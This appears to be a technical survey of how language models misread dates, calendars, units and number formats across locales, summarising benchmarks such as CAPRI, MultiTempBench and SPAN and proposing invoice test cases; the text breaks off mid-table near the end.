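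The same conversation appears at six cue levels. The first has only the user's final question, and the second adds a full conversation before it with nothing local in it. The third has one cue, the fourth has two, and the fifth is the complete conversation with both cues. At the sixth, the user states their country, as in "I am from France." The cues include names, shops, phone numbers, postal codes and date formats. In a chat about an old tractor, for example, the American user writes a date as 08/15/1952 and the French user writes one as 15/09/1952.

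At each level, the researchers asked for the user's country and the answer to the question in separate requests. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. The models almost never named the right country without cues, but they named it about 80% of the time with one cue and nearly always with two. Their choice of unit was correct 30–60% of the time without cues and improved much more slowly, so even with two cues it was far less accurate than their naming of the country. The cues were clear enough, because people who answered in the chatbot's place chose the expected unit 91% of the time, after the researchers excluded annotators who had not done the task properly.

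The gap appeared even though the prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. An extraction prompt for just the "due date" has no such instruction.

A model can get a high overall score for units on CAPRI without adapting to cues in the conversation. Most of CAPRI's ten countries use metric units, so a program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would score 74% without reading the conversations. The model's scores for each country show whether its answers follow the cues.

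Letting a model reason before it answered improved its choice of units somewhat, but telling it to infer the user's background first helped more. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the largest Qwen and Gemma models chose units almost as well as they identified countries, while smaller models were still noticeably worse at choosing units. The written reasoning explicitly linked the user's country to the answer in 93% of cases for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but in only 3% for the smallest. The models evidently had the relevant facts, and the instruction made the larger ones combine them.

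### Why "American default" is too simple

Without any cues, the CAPRI models most often replied that the user's country was unknown. When they named one, it was usually the United States, and Qwen3-VL-32B guessed it 94% of the time. Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans do not use for everyday measurements. For prices, however, Gemini answered in dollars every time, and the other models were similar.

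Word frequency in training data might explain why the models default to dollars. Miao and colleagues searched a large body of web text and found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined. But the models preferred kilometres per hour even though imperial units of speed were more common than metric ones in the same text. A tester therefore can't predict the default for one field from another, or from the country the model guesses. A model could assume American dollars, metric weights and day-first dates on the same page.

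The language of the conversation changes the model's default convention but doesn't fully determine it. In a small follow-up on prices, the researchers translated conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B then identified the country easily, but it still answered in dollars 29% of the time when the language was the only cue.

Knowing the country may not be enough to determine the convention. CAPRI leaves the UK out of its distance and room-size questions because British usage is mixed. Road signs use miles, but people often use metres for shorter lengths. In its answer key, British temperatures are in Celsius and speeds are in miles per hour, so a rule that maps "UK" to either "metric" or "imperial" would get one of them wrong. The answer key for a test of defaults needs an entry for each field in each locale, and some entries should allow more than one answer.

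### From answering users to reading documents

LocQA and CAPRI both test how models reply to people. In CAPRI the model chooses how to express a quantity, but in extraction it has to interpret a value someone else wrote. A model that gives French users euros and metres may still read 03/04/2026 in a French document as 4 March instead of 3 April. Neither study tests this kind of interpretation. LocQA does ask about the common date format, but a model can describe a format correctly and then fail to apply it to a string.

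CAPRI rewards a model for adapting to the user, but the relevant locale may be someone else's. When a customer in Seoul uploads an invoice from Milan, the date and the total follow the supplier's conventions. A model that has learned to adapt to its user could do worse here than one that does not adapt at all. How often this happens is unknown, but a tester could find out by keeping the document fixed and changing only the user's country in the prompt.

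Documents also differ in the cues they carry. A full invoice may have an address, a tax number, a currency sign and several other dates, which is more than CAPRI's two cues, while a cropped receipt may have none. The size of CAPRI's gap is therefore not an estimate of the error rate on either kind of document.

Some findings still give reason to test extraction. Models have defaults that vary with the field and the language. Pressing a model for one answer can make its default more visible. A model that correctly names a document's country may still misread the date. A tester can measure this gap in extraction by adapting CAPRI's levels to an invoice with an ambiguous due date.

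| Cue level | What the invoice contains | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 03/04/2026 and no local names, currency or address | The default convention |
| One indirect cue | The same, plus a Milan address | Whether a place changes the reading |
| Two cues | The same, plus an issue date of 25/03/2026 | Whether the model carries a format from one date to another |
| Explicit | The same, plus a note that dates are day first | Whether the model can apply the convention at all |

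At each level, the pipeline's normal request extracts the due date, and a request in a separate conversation asks which date format the document uses. The requests are kept separate because inferring the background first improved the answer in CAPRI, so a tester who asks about the format first would be measuring the pipeline with that remedy applied rather than its normal behavior.

The test also needs American versions of the same invoices, for example with a Chicago address and an issue date of 03/25/2026, because otherwise a model that always reads the day first would appear perfect. Suppose a tester runs 100 invoices with one cue, half of them day first and half month first. The model names the right format for 90 and extracts the right due date for 65. The gap between recognising the convention and applying it is 25 percentage points. The 65% is also only 15 points above the 50% that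 a program would get by always reading the month first.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that a model's apparent behaviour depends on which cue the researcher uses to signal a person's background. A model might respond to a Milan address but not to an Italian surname, so the tester should try several kinds of cue before concluding that the model can or cannot use context. The same graded invoices can later become part of a release test.

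The tester should run the level without cues twice, once with the ordinary schema and once with a schema that lets the model mark the date as undecidable. Some models will use that option. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of their questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context. If a model abstains under the second schema but writes 4 March under the first, the first schema is causing a silent failure by leaving no way to record doubt, and the tester can fix that without changing the model.

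## Checking dates and calendars

An invoice dated 03/04/2026 tests only whether a pipeline confuses the day and month. Two-digit years, week numbers and non-Gregorian calendars can also produce wrong values. Each wrong value in this table is a real date or week, so a schema check would accept it.

| What misleads | On the page | Meaning | Plausible wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-month order | 03/04/2026, from Milan | 3 April 2026 | 4 March 2026 |
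| Two-digit year | 03/04/35, a British patient's date of birth | 3 April 1935 | 3 April 2035 |
| Japanese era year | 8.4.3, on a form with the era name Reiwa already printed | 3 April 2026 | 8 April 2003 |
| Thai Buddhist year | 3/4/69 | 3 April 2026 | 3 April 1969 |
| Hijri (Islamic) date | 03/04/1447 | Late September 2025 | 3 April 1447 |
| Chinese lunar date | 25th day of the fourth month, 2024 | 1 June 2024 | 25 April 2024 |
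| First day of the week | Week 15 of 2027, from an American supplier | 4 to 10 April | 12 to 18 April |

The last row depends on how people count weeks. The international standard, ISO 8601, starts each week on Monday and counts the week with the year's first Thursday as week 1. Americans usually start the week on Sunday, and many count the week with 1 January as week 1. Because 1 January 2027 is a Friday, the two counts are a week apart for the whole year, and a delivery promised for week 15 could arrive a week earlier or later than the customer expects. None of the studies below tests week numbers.

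### Converting the year

Programs usually guess the century of a two-digit year from a fixed cut-off. Python's standard date parser turns 00 to 68 into 2000 to 2068 and 69 to 99 into 1969 to 1999. It would give the patient in the table a birth year of 2035. The field often determines the century, since a date of birth is in the past and a loan's final payment is usually in the future, but a fixed cut-off ignores the field.

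Japan starts a new era when a new emperor takes the throne, and the first year of an era is year 1. The conversion is therefore:

Gregorian year = year in which the era began + era year − 1

The Reiwa era began on 1 May 2019, so Reiwa 8 is 2019 + 8 − 1 = 2026. The month and day stay the same, so 令和8年4月3日 is 3 April 2026. The conversion needs the era name as well as the number, because year 8 of the previous era, Heisei, was 1996, and year 8 of Showa, the one before that, was 1933. If a form has the era name printed on it and the software extracts only the handwriting, converting the year requires guessing the era.

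Heisei 31 ended on 30 April 2019 and Reiwa 1 began the next day. Japanese documents often write the first year of an era as 元年 ("first year"), without a digit. Documents from before the change can also contain Heisei years later than 31. A driving licence issued in 2018 might expire in Heisei 35, which the formula correctly converts to 1989 + 35 − 1 = 2023, so a validation rule that rejects every year after Heisei 31 would reject a genuine licence.

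The Thai Buddhist calendar uses the Gregorian months and days, but its year is 543 higher, so 3/4/2569 is 3 April 2026. A year such as 2569 looks odd enough that someone may notice if the software fails to convert it, but two-digit years are more dangerous. Python's cut-off for two-digit years turns the Thai year 68 (2025) into 2068 and the Thai year 69 (2026) into 1969. A pipeline that used this parser would have dated Thai invoices 43 years too late until the end of 2025 and 57 years too early from 1 January 2026.

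Until 1940 the Thai year began on 1 April, so for January to March dates in older records, the Gregorian year is the Thai year minus 542, not 543. Someone born in February 2480 was born in February 1938, and a pension office that subtracts 543 would record that person as a year too old.

Converting Hijri or Chinese lunar dates to Gregorian dates requires a conversion table or a program, because subtracting a fixed number doesn't work. A Hijri year has about 354 days, so its months move through the seasons. In some countries a Hijri month begins only after someone sights the new moon, so the same Hijri date can fall on different Gregorian days in different countries. The Chinese lunar calendar adds an extra month in some years.

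### Inferring the order from the rest of the document

If a document contains the date 27/2/2024, its writer must be putting the day first, so a reader can take 3/2/2024 in the same document to mean 3 February.

Programs used this inference long before language models. *Extending an Information Extraction Tool Set to Central and Eastern European Languages*, by Ignat, Pouliquen and colleagues, describes a rule-based tool that the European Commission's research centre built in the early 2000s. The tool first checks whether either of the first two numbers is too large to be a month, which settles the order in 12/31/03. For a date such as 01/02/03, it looks for other dates in the text that reveal the order. If it finds none, it assumes day first, a default that the operator can change. In a test on 87,000 words of English, the tool found every complete date and made no errors on them, but the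 paper does not report how many of those dates were ambiguous.

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was much worse at this. GitHub's *update uni-finder pdf-parse-mode to v1.26*, a page about a copy of OpenAI's public collection of model tests, contains the text of a proposed test called "Date Format Inference". Each of its 100 questions pairs an ambiguous date with one that must be day first. In one, Jane's lecture is on 3/6/2028 and Anna's is on 25/11/2028, and the model has to name the month of Jane's lecture. According to the proposal, GPT-3.5 got about 30% right and seemed to default to month first. It did much better when the unambiguous date came first.

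A model that always read the month first would have scored zero on these questions, and one that guessed at random between the two readings would have scored about 50%. A score of 30% is consistent with a model that reads the month first by default but sometimes switches because of the other date.

Like the graded invoices described earlier, these questions need American versions, because every correct answer puts the day first. Some also mention London, Paris, Rome or Amsterdam, which hints at that order.

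Another date settles the order of day and month only if its day is above 12. If dates are spread evenly over the year, 221 of 365 meet this condition, so one other date is enough 61% of the time, and at least one of three others is enough 94% of the time. But dates on the same invoice are usually related. If payment is due 30 days after issue, an invoice issued in the first twelve days of a month will nearly always fall due in the first twelve days of the next, so neither date settles the order. Of the 144 such issue dates in a non-leap year, only 9, or 6%, have a due date that does.

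An invoice's payment term can help show which date format it uses. If an invoice says "30 days" and has the dates 03/04/2026 and 03/05/2026, the dates are 30 days apart if read day-first and one day apart if read month-first. A test should include this case because it checks whether the model can combine a date with other information on the page.

The inference can also go wrong when a document includes dates from more than one writer. An invoice from Milan may quote the date of an American customer's order, 03/25/2026. A model that applied that month-first format to the whole page would misread the invoice date, 03/04/2026, as 4 March instead of 3 April.

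### No error rate for current models

No published study appears to have measured how often the strongest models of late 2026 swap the day and month in ambiguous dates. Individual examples exist, but too few to estimate an error rate.

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested five small open models, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on translating sentences containing dates, times or numbers between English and German. The sentences came from the European Parliament, the European Medicines Agency and news commentary. Each translated value could earn one point for being correct and another for having the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 81% for dates translated into German but 64% for dates translated into English. When simply asked to translate, all five models did worse on dates into English than into German.

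Specifying British English and German as used in Germany in the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's score for translating dates into English from 64% to 75%, but cut its score for times of day from 75% to 38%. A team that adds a locale to a prompt to fix dates should therefore retest the other fields.

Kaye's scores can't show whether a model swapped the day and month, because the scoring program accepted both British and American readings. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) uses similar scoring. One of its questions asks for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, and the answer key accepts both 18 November 1997, counted from 5 April, and 17 December 1997, counted from 4 May. This is fair when a question has two valid answers, but a model could read every such date month first without losing a point.

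### How a model splits a date

*Date Fragments* was mainly about how tokenisers split dates. A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, before a language model processes it. Most tokenisers choose these pieces by how often sequences of characters occur in a body of text, and have no rule that keeps a year or a month in one piece.

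The researchers compared how tokenisers split 10271606, which is 27 October 1606 with the month first and no separators.

| Tokeniser | Pieces | Date fragmentation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based ideal | 10, 27, 1606 | 0.00 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 and GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 | 0.40 |
| Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek | Eight single digits | 0.55 |

The date fragmentation ratio, F, measures how far a tokeniser's pieces differ from the ideal ones:

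F = 0.10 × S + 0.10 × D + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ

S is 1 if the tokeniser breaks up the year, month or day, and D is 1 if it loses the separators. N is the number of pieces, and N_b is the number in the ideal split. θ runs from 0, when the pieces match the ideal ones, to 1, when they have none in common. GPT-4o's tokeniser breaks up the parts of this date and produces the ideal number of pieces, but none of them match the ideal ones, so F = 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40.

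Not all the published values follow from the formula. For eight single digits, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65, but the paper lists 0.55, so the ratio is best treated as a rough guide.

The researchers then tested GPT-4o-mini and open models of up to 14 billion parameters on 6,500 questions in 21 date formats. They report that heavy fragmentation was associated with accuracy losses of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.2% of questions correctly when dates had slashes (DD/MM/YYYY) but 61.2% when they had no separators (DDMMYYYY).

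GPT-4o-mini also scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025 but 58.2% on later ones. The paper classes dates after 2025 as future dates, but they now appear on new invoices. Newer models have probably seen more of these dates in training, so the gap may be smaller today.

The evidence that fragmentation caused these losses is weak. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.61 across models and periods, and −0.42 across models and formats, but the models also differed in size and training. Many questions required knowledge of the world, such as which team a footballer played for on a certain date, and a model may have learned less about earlier centuries. In the task closest to normalisation, models had to determine whether two differently written dates were the same. Every model scored at least 88% on it, including one with only half a billion parameters.

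*DateLogicQA* (Bhatia, Tang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar effect of format. It tested 12 models, all now old, on 190 questions in seven date formats, and people graded the answers. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 63% correct. Across the models, accuracy was 54% to 57% when the date included the name of the month, but 31% to 34% when it gave the number of the day in the year, a form that some manufacturers print on packaging.

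DateLogicQA's example of that form mistakenly lists 113/1616 as 23 April 1616. Because 1616 was a leap year, day 113 was 22 April. A tester who converts dates to build an answer key should check the key with a second program.

### Why splitting matters more in some languages

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other languages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their test, MultiTempBench, starts from 750 English questions about adding to dates, converting time zones and placing events before or after a date. They translated the questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language with little text online. They then wrote each version in four date formats, some using the Hijri or Chinese lunar calendar, for a total of 15,000 questions. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and open models such as Gemma 3 and Llama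 3.1. None of the 20 was among the strongest models of late 2026.

The researchers treated Arabic and Hausa as low-resource languages, meaning languages with relatively little training text. In both, more fragmentation predicted lower accuracy, with a regression coefficient of −0.126. In English, German and Chinese, the coefficient was 0.009, which was not statistically significant. A better predictor in those three languages was how neatly a model's internal representations placed dates in order along a line. The researchers suggest that models see split dates often enough in high-resource languages to learn to reassemble them.

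Fragmentation does not explain why Hausa scores were low. By the paper's measure, every model's tokeniser split ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones, yet every model listed did worse in Hausa. The finding concerns differences within a language, and it rests on only two low-resource languages. It gives testers a reason to measure accuracy separately in each language instead of relying on a good English score.

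| Model | Arabic | Chinese | English | German | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 66.0% | 54.3% | 70.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.3% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 39.7% | 55.7% | 66.3% | 62.7% | 28.7% |

GPT-4o scores 17 points lower in English than in Arabic, which is surprising. Day-month order might be part of the reason. A quarter of the English questions use day-first dates such as 03/07/2023, which a model that reads English dates month first would take as 7 March instead of 3 July. The Arabic questions include the same format, so this explanation works only if GPT-4o reads the month first in English but not in Arabic, which is possible because defaults can change with the language.

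However, according to the scoring instructions, the answer key lists every valid reading of an ambiguous date, and any of them is correct. If the key does this consistently, a month-first reading loses no points. Even if it doesn't, the effect is too small to explain the whole gap. Of the 365 dates in a year, 132 are ambiguous, so about 36% of the dates in a quarter of the questions would be at risk, or 9% of all English questions. The published scores average over the four formats, but comparing GPT-4o's English results for the formats 03/07/2023 and 2023-07-03 would show whether order matters.

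Other results may also be unreliable. The paper lists identical scores for OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B in all five languages, which looks like a copying error. Qwen 3 14B scored 19.0% in English, while the much smaller Qwen 3 4B scored 54.7%. This gap may come from how the researchers ran the models or scored their answers.

### Eras, lunar months and conversion tools

Japanese era years are a good test of whether a model that can convert a date can also calculate with it. In *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested four models trained mainly on English, five built for Japanese, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, all of which are now old. The Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 converted years to and from the Gregorian calendar almost perfectly, while some of the mainly English models failed often. The conversion test covered 1868 to 2019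 and left out Reiwa years, the ones used on new documents.

Calculating dates across a change of era was harder. The researchers took 500 dates from the years just before each change and asked for the date ten years later. For example, ten years after 19 September Heisei 27 is 19 September Reiwa 7. One Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, got 99% right for the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% for Showa to Heisei. The English models got almost none right even for these recent changes, and DeepSeek V3 did poorly on the older ones.

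Some models added ten to the era year and answered "Heisei 37". Others were off by one year because they did not account for the two eras sharing a calendar year. When a pipeline has to calculate the end of a ten-year warranty, it is safer to have the model copy the era date and let ordinary code convert it and add the ten years.

In a third task, models had to give the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people. All were more accurate with Gregorian years than with Japanese era years. Even after seeing three examples with era years, they sometimes answered with Gregorian years, so a field that needs an era year can receive a Gregorian one instead.

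*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests how well language models convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others: Chinese lunar, Islamic, Hebrew, Persian and Shaka, the Indian national calendar. Each of the 37,380 questions gives a date in one calendar and requires the date some days, weeks or years earlier or later in another. The starting dates run from 1960 to 2060. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, averaged 34.5% accuracy and were less accurate on later dates.

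Even that average may overstate the models' ability. Some questions ask whether a given answer is right, and it always is, so a model that always replied "yes" would get them all right. Every model also did 4 to 17 points worse when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it, and normalisation usually requires converting into it.

GPT-4o reached 95.3% accuracy when it wrote code that called a calendar-conversion function, compared with 43.7% when it used web search. Web search improved its accuracy on future dates by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 59.3% without tools. A pipeline that handles these calendars should therefore use a conversion program, whatever model it runs.

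The researchers measured the 95.3% against an answer key produced by the same function, so an error in the function would count as correct. One example in the function's documentation is wrong. It gives the lunar date of Chinese New Year 2025 as 2025-01-29, which is the Gregorian date. The lunar date is the first day of the first month. The function also writes lunar dates in the same format as Gregorian ones. It converts 1 June 2024 to the lunar date 2024-04-25, which would be 37 days early if a program stored it without a label and it was later read as Gregorian.

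A conversion tool also cannot resolve ambiguity in the original date. Every question in SPAN names the calendar and spells out the month, but a real form may do neither. A date written as 03/04/2569 could mean 3 April or 4 March, and the tool would convert either one equally well.

### Date cases to include in a test

Each case below needs the surrounding document as well as the date, and the Japanese, Thai, Arabic and Chinese cases should appear in the original script. A Hijri case should also specify which country's calendar applies, since the correct answer can differ by a day between countries.

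| Case | What the document contains | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 03/04/2026 alone | Undecidable |
| Later date settles the order | 03/04/2026, then 27/04/2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| American version | 03/04/2026, then 04/27/2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| Earlier date settles the order | 27/02/2026, then 03/04/2026 | 3 April 2026 |
| Payment term settles the order | 03/04/2026 and 03/05/2026, with "30 days" | 3 April and 3 May 2026 |
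| Two writers | Milan invoice of 03/04/2026 that quotes a Chicago order of 03/25/2026 | 3 April and 25 March 2026 |
| Two-digit year | 03/04/35 as a British patient's date of birth, and as the final payment date of a British loan | 3 April 1935 and 3 April 2035 |
| No separators | 03042026 on a British form | 3 April 2026 |
| Change of era | 30 April Heisei 31, and 1 May of the first year of Reiwa, written 元年 | 30 April and 1 May 2019 |
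| Era year that never happened | Licence that expires on 3 April Heisei 35 | 3 April 2023 |
| Thai year | 3/4/2569 and 3/4/69 on Thai invoices | 3 April 2026 for both |
| Hijri date | 27 Rajab 1456 | 10 October 2034, give or take a day by country |
| Chinese lunar date | 25th day of the fourth month, 2024 | 1 June 2024 |
| Week number | Week 15 of 2027, from a German supplier and from an American one | Weeks starting 12 April and 4 April |

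## Checking numbers, digits and units

A number with a single point or comma followed by exactly three digits, such as 1.234 or 1,234, is ambiguous because the mark could be a decimal or thousands separator. If a model picks the wrong reading, the value is off by a factor of 1,000, as on the Milan invoice.

Most other patterns have only one reading.

| On the page | Value | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
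| 1.234 | 1234 or 1.234 | Nothing |
| 12.50 | 12.5 | Only two digits follow the point |
| 1.234,56 | 1234.56 | The last of two different signs marks the decimals |
| 1.234.567 | 1234567 | A number has only one decimal mark, so a repeated sign marks groups |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | Nobody starts a grouped number with zero |
| 1234.567 | 1234.567 | A writer who grouped digits would also have split the 1234 |

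People usually write quantities, salaries and populations without decimals, so any such number from 1,000 to 999,999 is ambiguous if it has a thousands separator. Prices with cents are safer, because 1.234,00 has only one reading.

The type of field sometimes rules out one reading of a number. A total in euros has at most two decimal places, so 1.234 at the foot of an invoice must mean 1,234 euros. But petrol can cost 1.234 euros a litre, and prices in Kuwaiti dinars often have three decimal places because a dinar is worth 1,000 fils.

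Adding up the invoice can also show whether a point marks thousands or decimals. If the net amount is 1.000, the tax is 220 and the total is 1.220, the points must mark thousands, because 1 plus 220 is not 1.22. Checking that quantity times price equals the total doesn't help, because three items at 1.234 come to 3.702 under either reading. That check will pass even when the price and the total are both wrong by a factor of 1,000.

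Software can also misread an unambiguous number. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models in Greek, describes this fault in its own scoring program. The program deleted commas and treated every point as a decimal mark, so it read 114.200, a correct answer in Greek notation, as 114.2 and marked it wrong. It would also turn 3,5 into 35, which could make a wrong answer count as right. Only 5 of 1,100 maths answers lost a mark this way, but all five were in Greek notation, so a test in English would not have revealed the fault.

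*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a similar assumption in public scoring code for MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The code treats the point as a decimal mark and drops the zeros after it, so a German answer of 2.000, meaning two thousand, would become 2. A team that evaluates its pipeline with code like this could blame the model for the scorer's mistakes.

### Separators by locale

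*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a newer maths test, uses a scorer that sets the separators by language. The scorer reads commas as decimal marks in nine languages, including German, French and Portuguese, and points as decimal marks in the others. This is an improvement, but people who share a language can still write numbers differently.

The main public record of these differences is the Common Locale Data Repository (CLDR), a database from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text characters. Many programming languages copy from it. The examples below follow a table that a script generated from CLDR version 42 for Dart, Google's programming language.

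| Locale | How people usually write 1234567.89 |
|---|---|
| German, Germany | 1.234.567,89 |
| German, Austria | 1 234 567,89 |
| German, Switzerland | 1’234’567.89 |
| Spanish, Spain | 1.234.567,89 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 1,234,567.89 |
| English, United States | 1,234,567.89 |
| English, South Africa | 1 234 567,89 |
| English, India | 12,34,567.89 |
| Arabic, Egypt | ١٬٢٣٤٬٥٦٧٫٨٩ |

Knowing that a document is in English is not enough to interpret its numbers. In an English document from Johannesburg, 1,234 kg may mean a little over one kilogram if the writer uses a decimal comma, or more than a tonne if the writer uses a decimal point, as many South Africans do. CLDR records the usual preference in a place, so it cannot confirm which convention a particular writer followed.

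French speakers in Switzerland use a decimal comma for ordinary numbers and a decimal point for money, according to LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “Swiss French” (fr_CH)*. The Unicode Consortium's standard for locale data allows a separate decimal sign for currency, but Dart's table has only one decimal sign per locale. A program that relied on that table would expect a comma in Swiss French prices.

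### Lakh, ten-thousands and billion

Indians group the last three digits of a large number and the rest in pairs, so they write the American 1,234,567 as 12,34,567. A program that deletes the commas gets the right value. A program that accepts only groups of three rejects the number, but the error is visible.

The Indian number words lakh (100,000) and crore (10,000,000) are more dangerous. Tables in Indian company accounts are often headed "₹ in lakhs", so a cell containing 1,234.56 means 123,456,000 rupees. If the model extracts the cell and ignores the heading, the stored amount is 100,000 times too small.

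Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers count in ten-thousands. In Japanese, 万 is 10,000 and 億 is 100,000,000, so 3.5万 is 35,000 and 1億2000万 is 120,000,000. A model that mistook 万 for "thousand" would return a tenth of the true amount, which may still look reasonable for a salary or a rent. Some writers also use commas or other marks to separate digits into groups of four, as in the Unicode standard's example of 1,0000,0000.

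In modern English, "billion" means a thousand million, but German *Billion*, Spanish *billón* and French *billion* mean a million million, as does "billion" in many British documents from before the mid-1970s. A model that translates German *Billion* as "billion" makes the amount 1,000 times too small. The German word for a thousand million is *Milliarde*, often shortened to *Mrd.* The studies below don't cover lakh, crore or the two meanings of "billion", so testers need their own cases for them.

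### Digits in other scripts

Documents in Hindi, Bengali, Arabic, Persian and Thai may use digits from their own scripts. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, 1729 is written १७२९. Each digit has exactly one Western equivalent, so ordinary code can convert the number, as Python's built-in int function does.

Software needs rules as well as a list of digits to read Chinese numerals, because 三百八十二万 means "three hundred and eighty-two ten-thousands", or 3,820,000. The Unicode standard also provides for a separate set of numerals for financial amounts, because a forger can alter an ordinary Chinese numeral by adding strokes, such as the two that turn 一 (1) into 三 (3). A test on Chinese cheques should include the financial forms, such as 壹 for 1 and 叁 for 3.

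Text recognition can silently misread non-Western digits, since some look like Western digits with different values. The Bengali number ৪৭ is 47 but looks like 89. The Arabic five, ٥, looks like a zero, and the Arabic zero, ٠, is a dot that a poor scan can lose.

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models handle these digits. They rewrote 336 sums in 20 other scripts and tested nine models, but focused on the four largest: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. All four are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The five small models mostly failed even to recognise the scripts.

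The four large models first had to convert 30 numbers per script into Western digits. All of them converted every Devanagari, Bengali and Thai number correctly, but they were much less reliable on some other commonly used scripts.

| Model | Chinese numerals | Perso-Arabic digits | Burmese digits | Average of 20 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
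| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 100% | 43% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 100% | 0% | 77% |

Arithmetic was far harder. When the researchers changed only the digits and left the rest of the prompt in English, accuracy fell by roughly 66–87% on average. However, the models also had to answer in the same script as the changed digits, and the scorer required an exact match, so a model that did the sum correctly but answered in Western digits would have failed. Most pipelines store Western digits, so the conversion results are a better guide to extraction than the arithmetic ones.

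Telling the models the name of the script did not noticeably help. Translating "plus" or "divided by" into a language that uses the script did help, and a list of digit equivalents helped most, though it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In the researchers' statistical model, the list multiplied the odds of a right answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) by about 1.8, while Devanagari digits divided them by about 7. The statistical model excludes Gemini, which got too few sums right, and the five scripts that most of the language models could not handle.

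The list also needs checking. In Reddy and colleagues' sample prompt, the Chinese character for 100,000,000 is listed as 100,000. Anyone who copied the prompt into a pipeline would give the model a conversion that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

### Six separator styles

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues used Western digits for the same sums and changed only the separators. When they accepted an answer in any format, most of the large models did almost as well as on plain numbers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on formatted numbers throughout. The large drops in accuracy came when the model had to answer in the same style as the question.

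The researchers separated these effects with a logistic regression, a statistical model in which a question feature with coefficient b multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^b. A negative coefficient therefore lowers the odds. The baseline is an addition question in the American style with any answer format accepted.

The reversed style, as in 922.436,38, has a coefficient of −2.259, which multiplies the odds of a correct sum by e^−2.259, or about 0.10. If a model gets 95% of sums right in the American style, its odds are 19 to 1. In the reversed style, they fall to about 2 to 1, or 66%. The table applies the same calculation to each kind of prompt.

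| What the model had to do | Coefficient | American style | Reversed style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in any format | 0 | 95% | 66% |
| Answer in the same style | −0.793 | 90% | 47% |
| The same, with a hint that names the separators | −0.075 | 95% | 65% |
| The same, with two worked examples | +1.694 | 99% | 92% |

These percentages illustrate the regression coefficients and are not measured scores. The regression assumes that the reversed style has the same negative effect under every prompt, but most large models performed well with it when any answer format was acceptable. The 66% is therefore probably too low and the 47% too high.

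Adding a hint to the same task raises the coefficient from −0.793 to −0.075, which recovers about nine-tenths of the loss relative to the easier task of answering in any format. Reddy and colleagues conclude that hints make no noticeable difference, apparently because −0.075 is close to zero, but that coefficient compares the hinted task with the easier one. A hint is therefore worth including, although worked examples did much better.

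The reversed style was the hardest of the six, though not the rarest. It made up 6.6% of formatted numbers in samples of web text, compared with 2.1% for the style with apostrophes. The researchers point out that groups of digits separated by points often occur in internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Another possible reason is that the reversed style swaps the familiar meanings of the comma and the point, so the model can always misread a number as American.

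The published error counts can't confirm this, because the researchers would class a misread separator as an arithmetic error, along with ordinary mistakes in addition. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, for example, the first number shows that the point marks thousands, so the answer is 926,795.38. A model that read the second number as a little over four would get 922,440.739. The researchers also dropped 55 sums whose numbers did not fit one style consistently, so the study does not show how a model reads 1.234 on its own.

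Some of the study's country labels are wrong, so readers looking up a particular market could find the wrong result. Reddy and colleagues assign Russia a decimal point, but LocalePlanet's *ICU Locale “Russian” (ru)*, which comes from a software library that uses CLDR data, gives a comma. Russian invoices therefore belong with the style the researchers label French, which has a coefficient of −1.460 instead of −0.991. They also give Switzerland an apostrophe with a decimal comma, whereas CLDR gives German-speaking Switzerland an apostrophe with a decimal point, a combination they did not test. They list Latin America under the reversed style, although Mexicans use the American one.

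### Rules and worked examples in the prompt

Kaye's test of English–German translation also compared four methods. The five small models translated directly, translated with the separator and time rules in the prompt, or explained their steps before translating. In the fourth method, post-editing, a program converted the dates, times and numbers after the model translated the sentence. The table shows the average score across models and kinds of value.

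| Method | Locale not named | Locale named |
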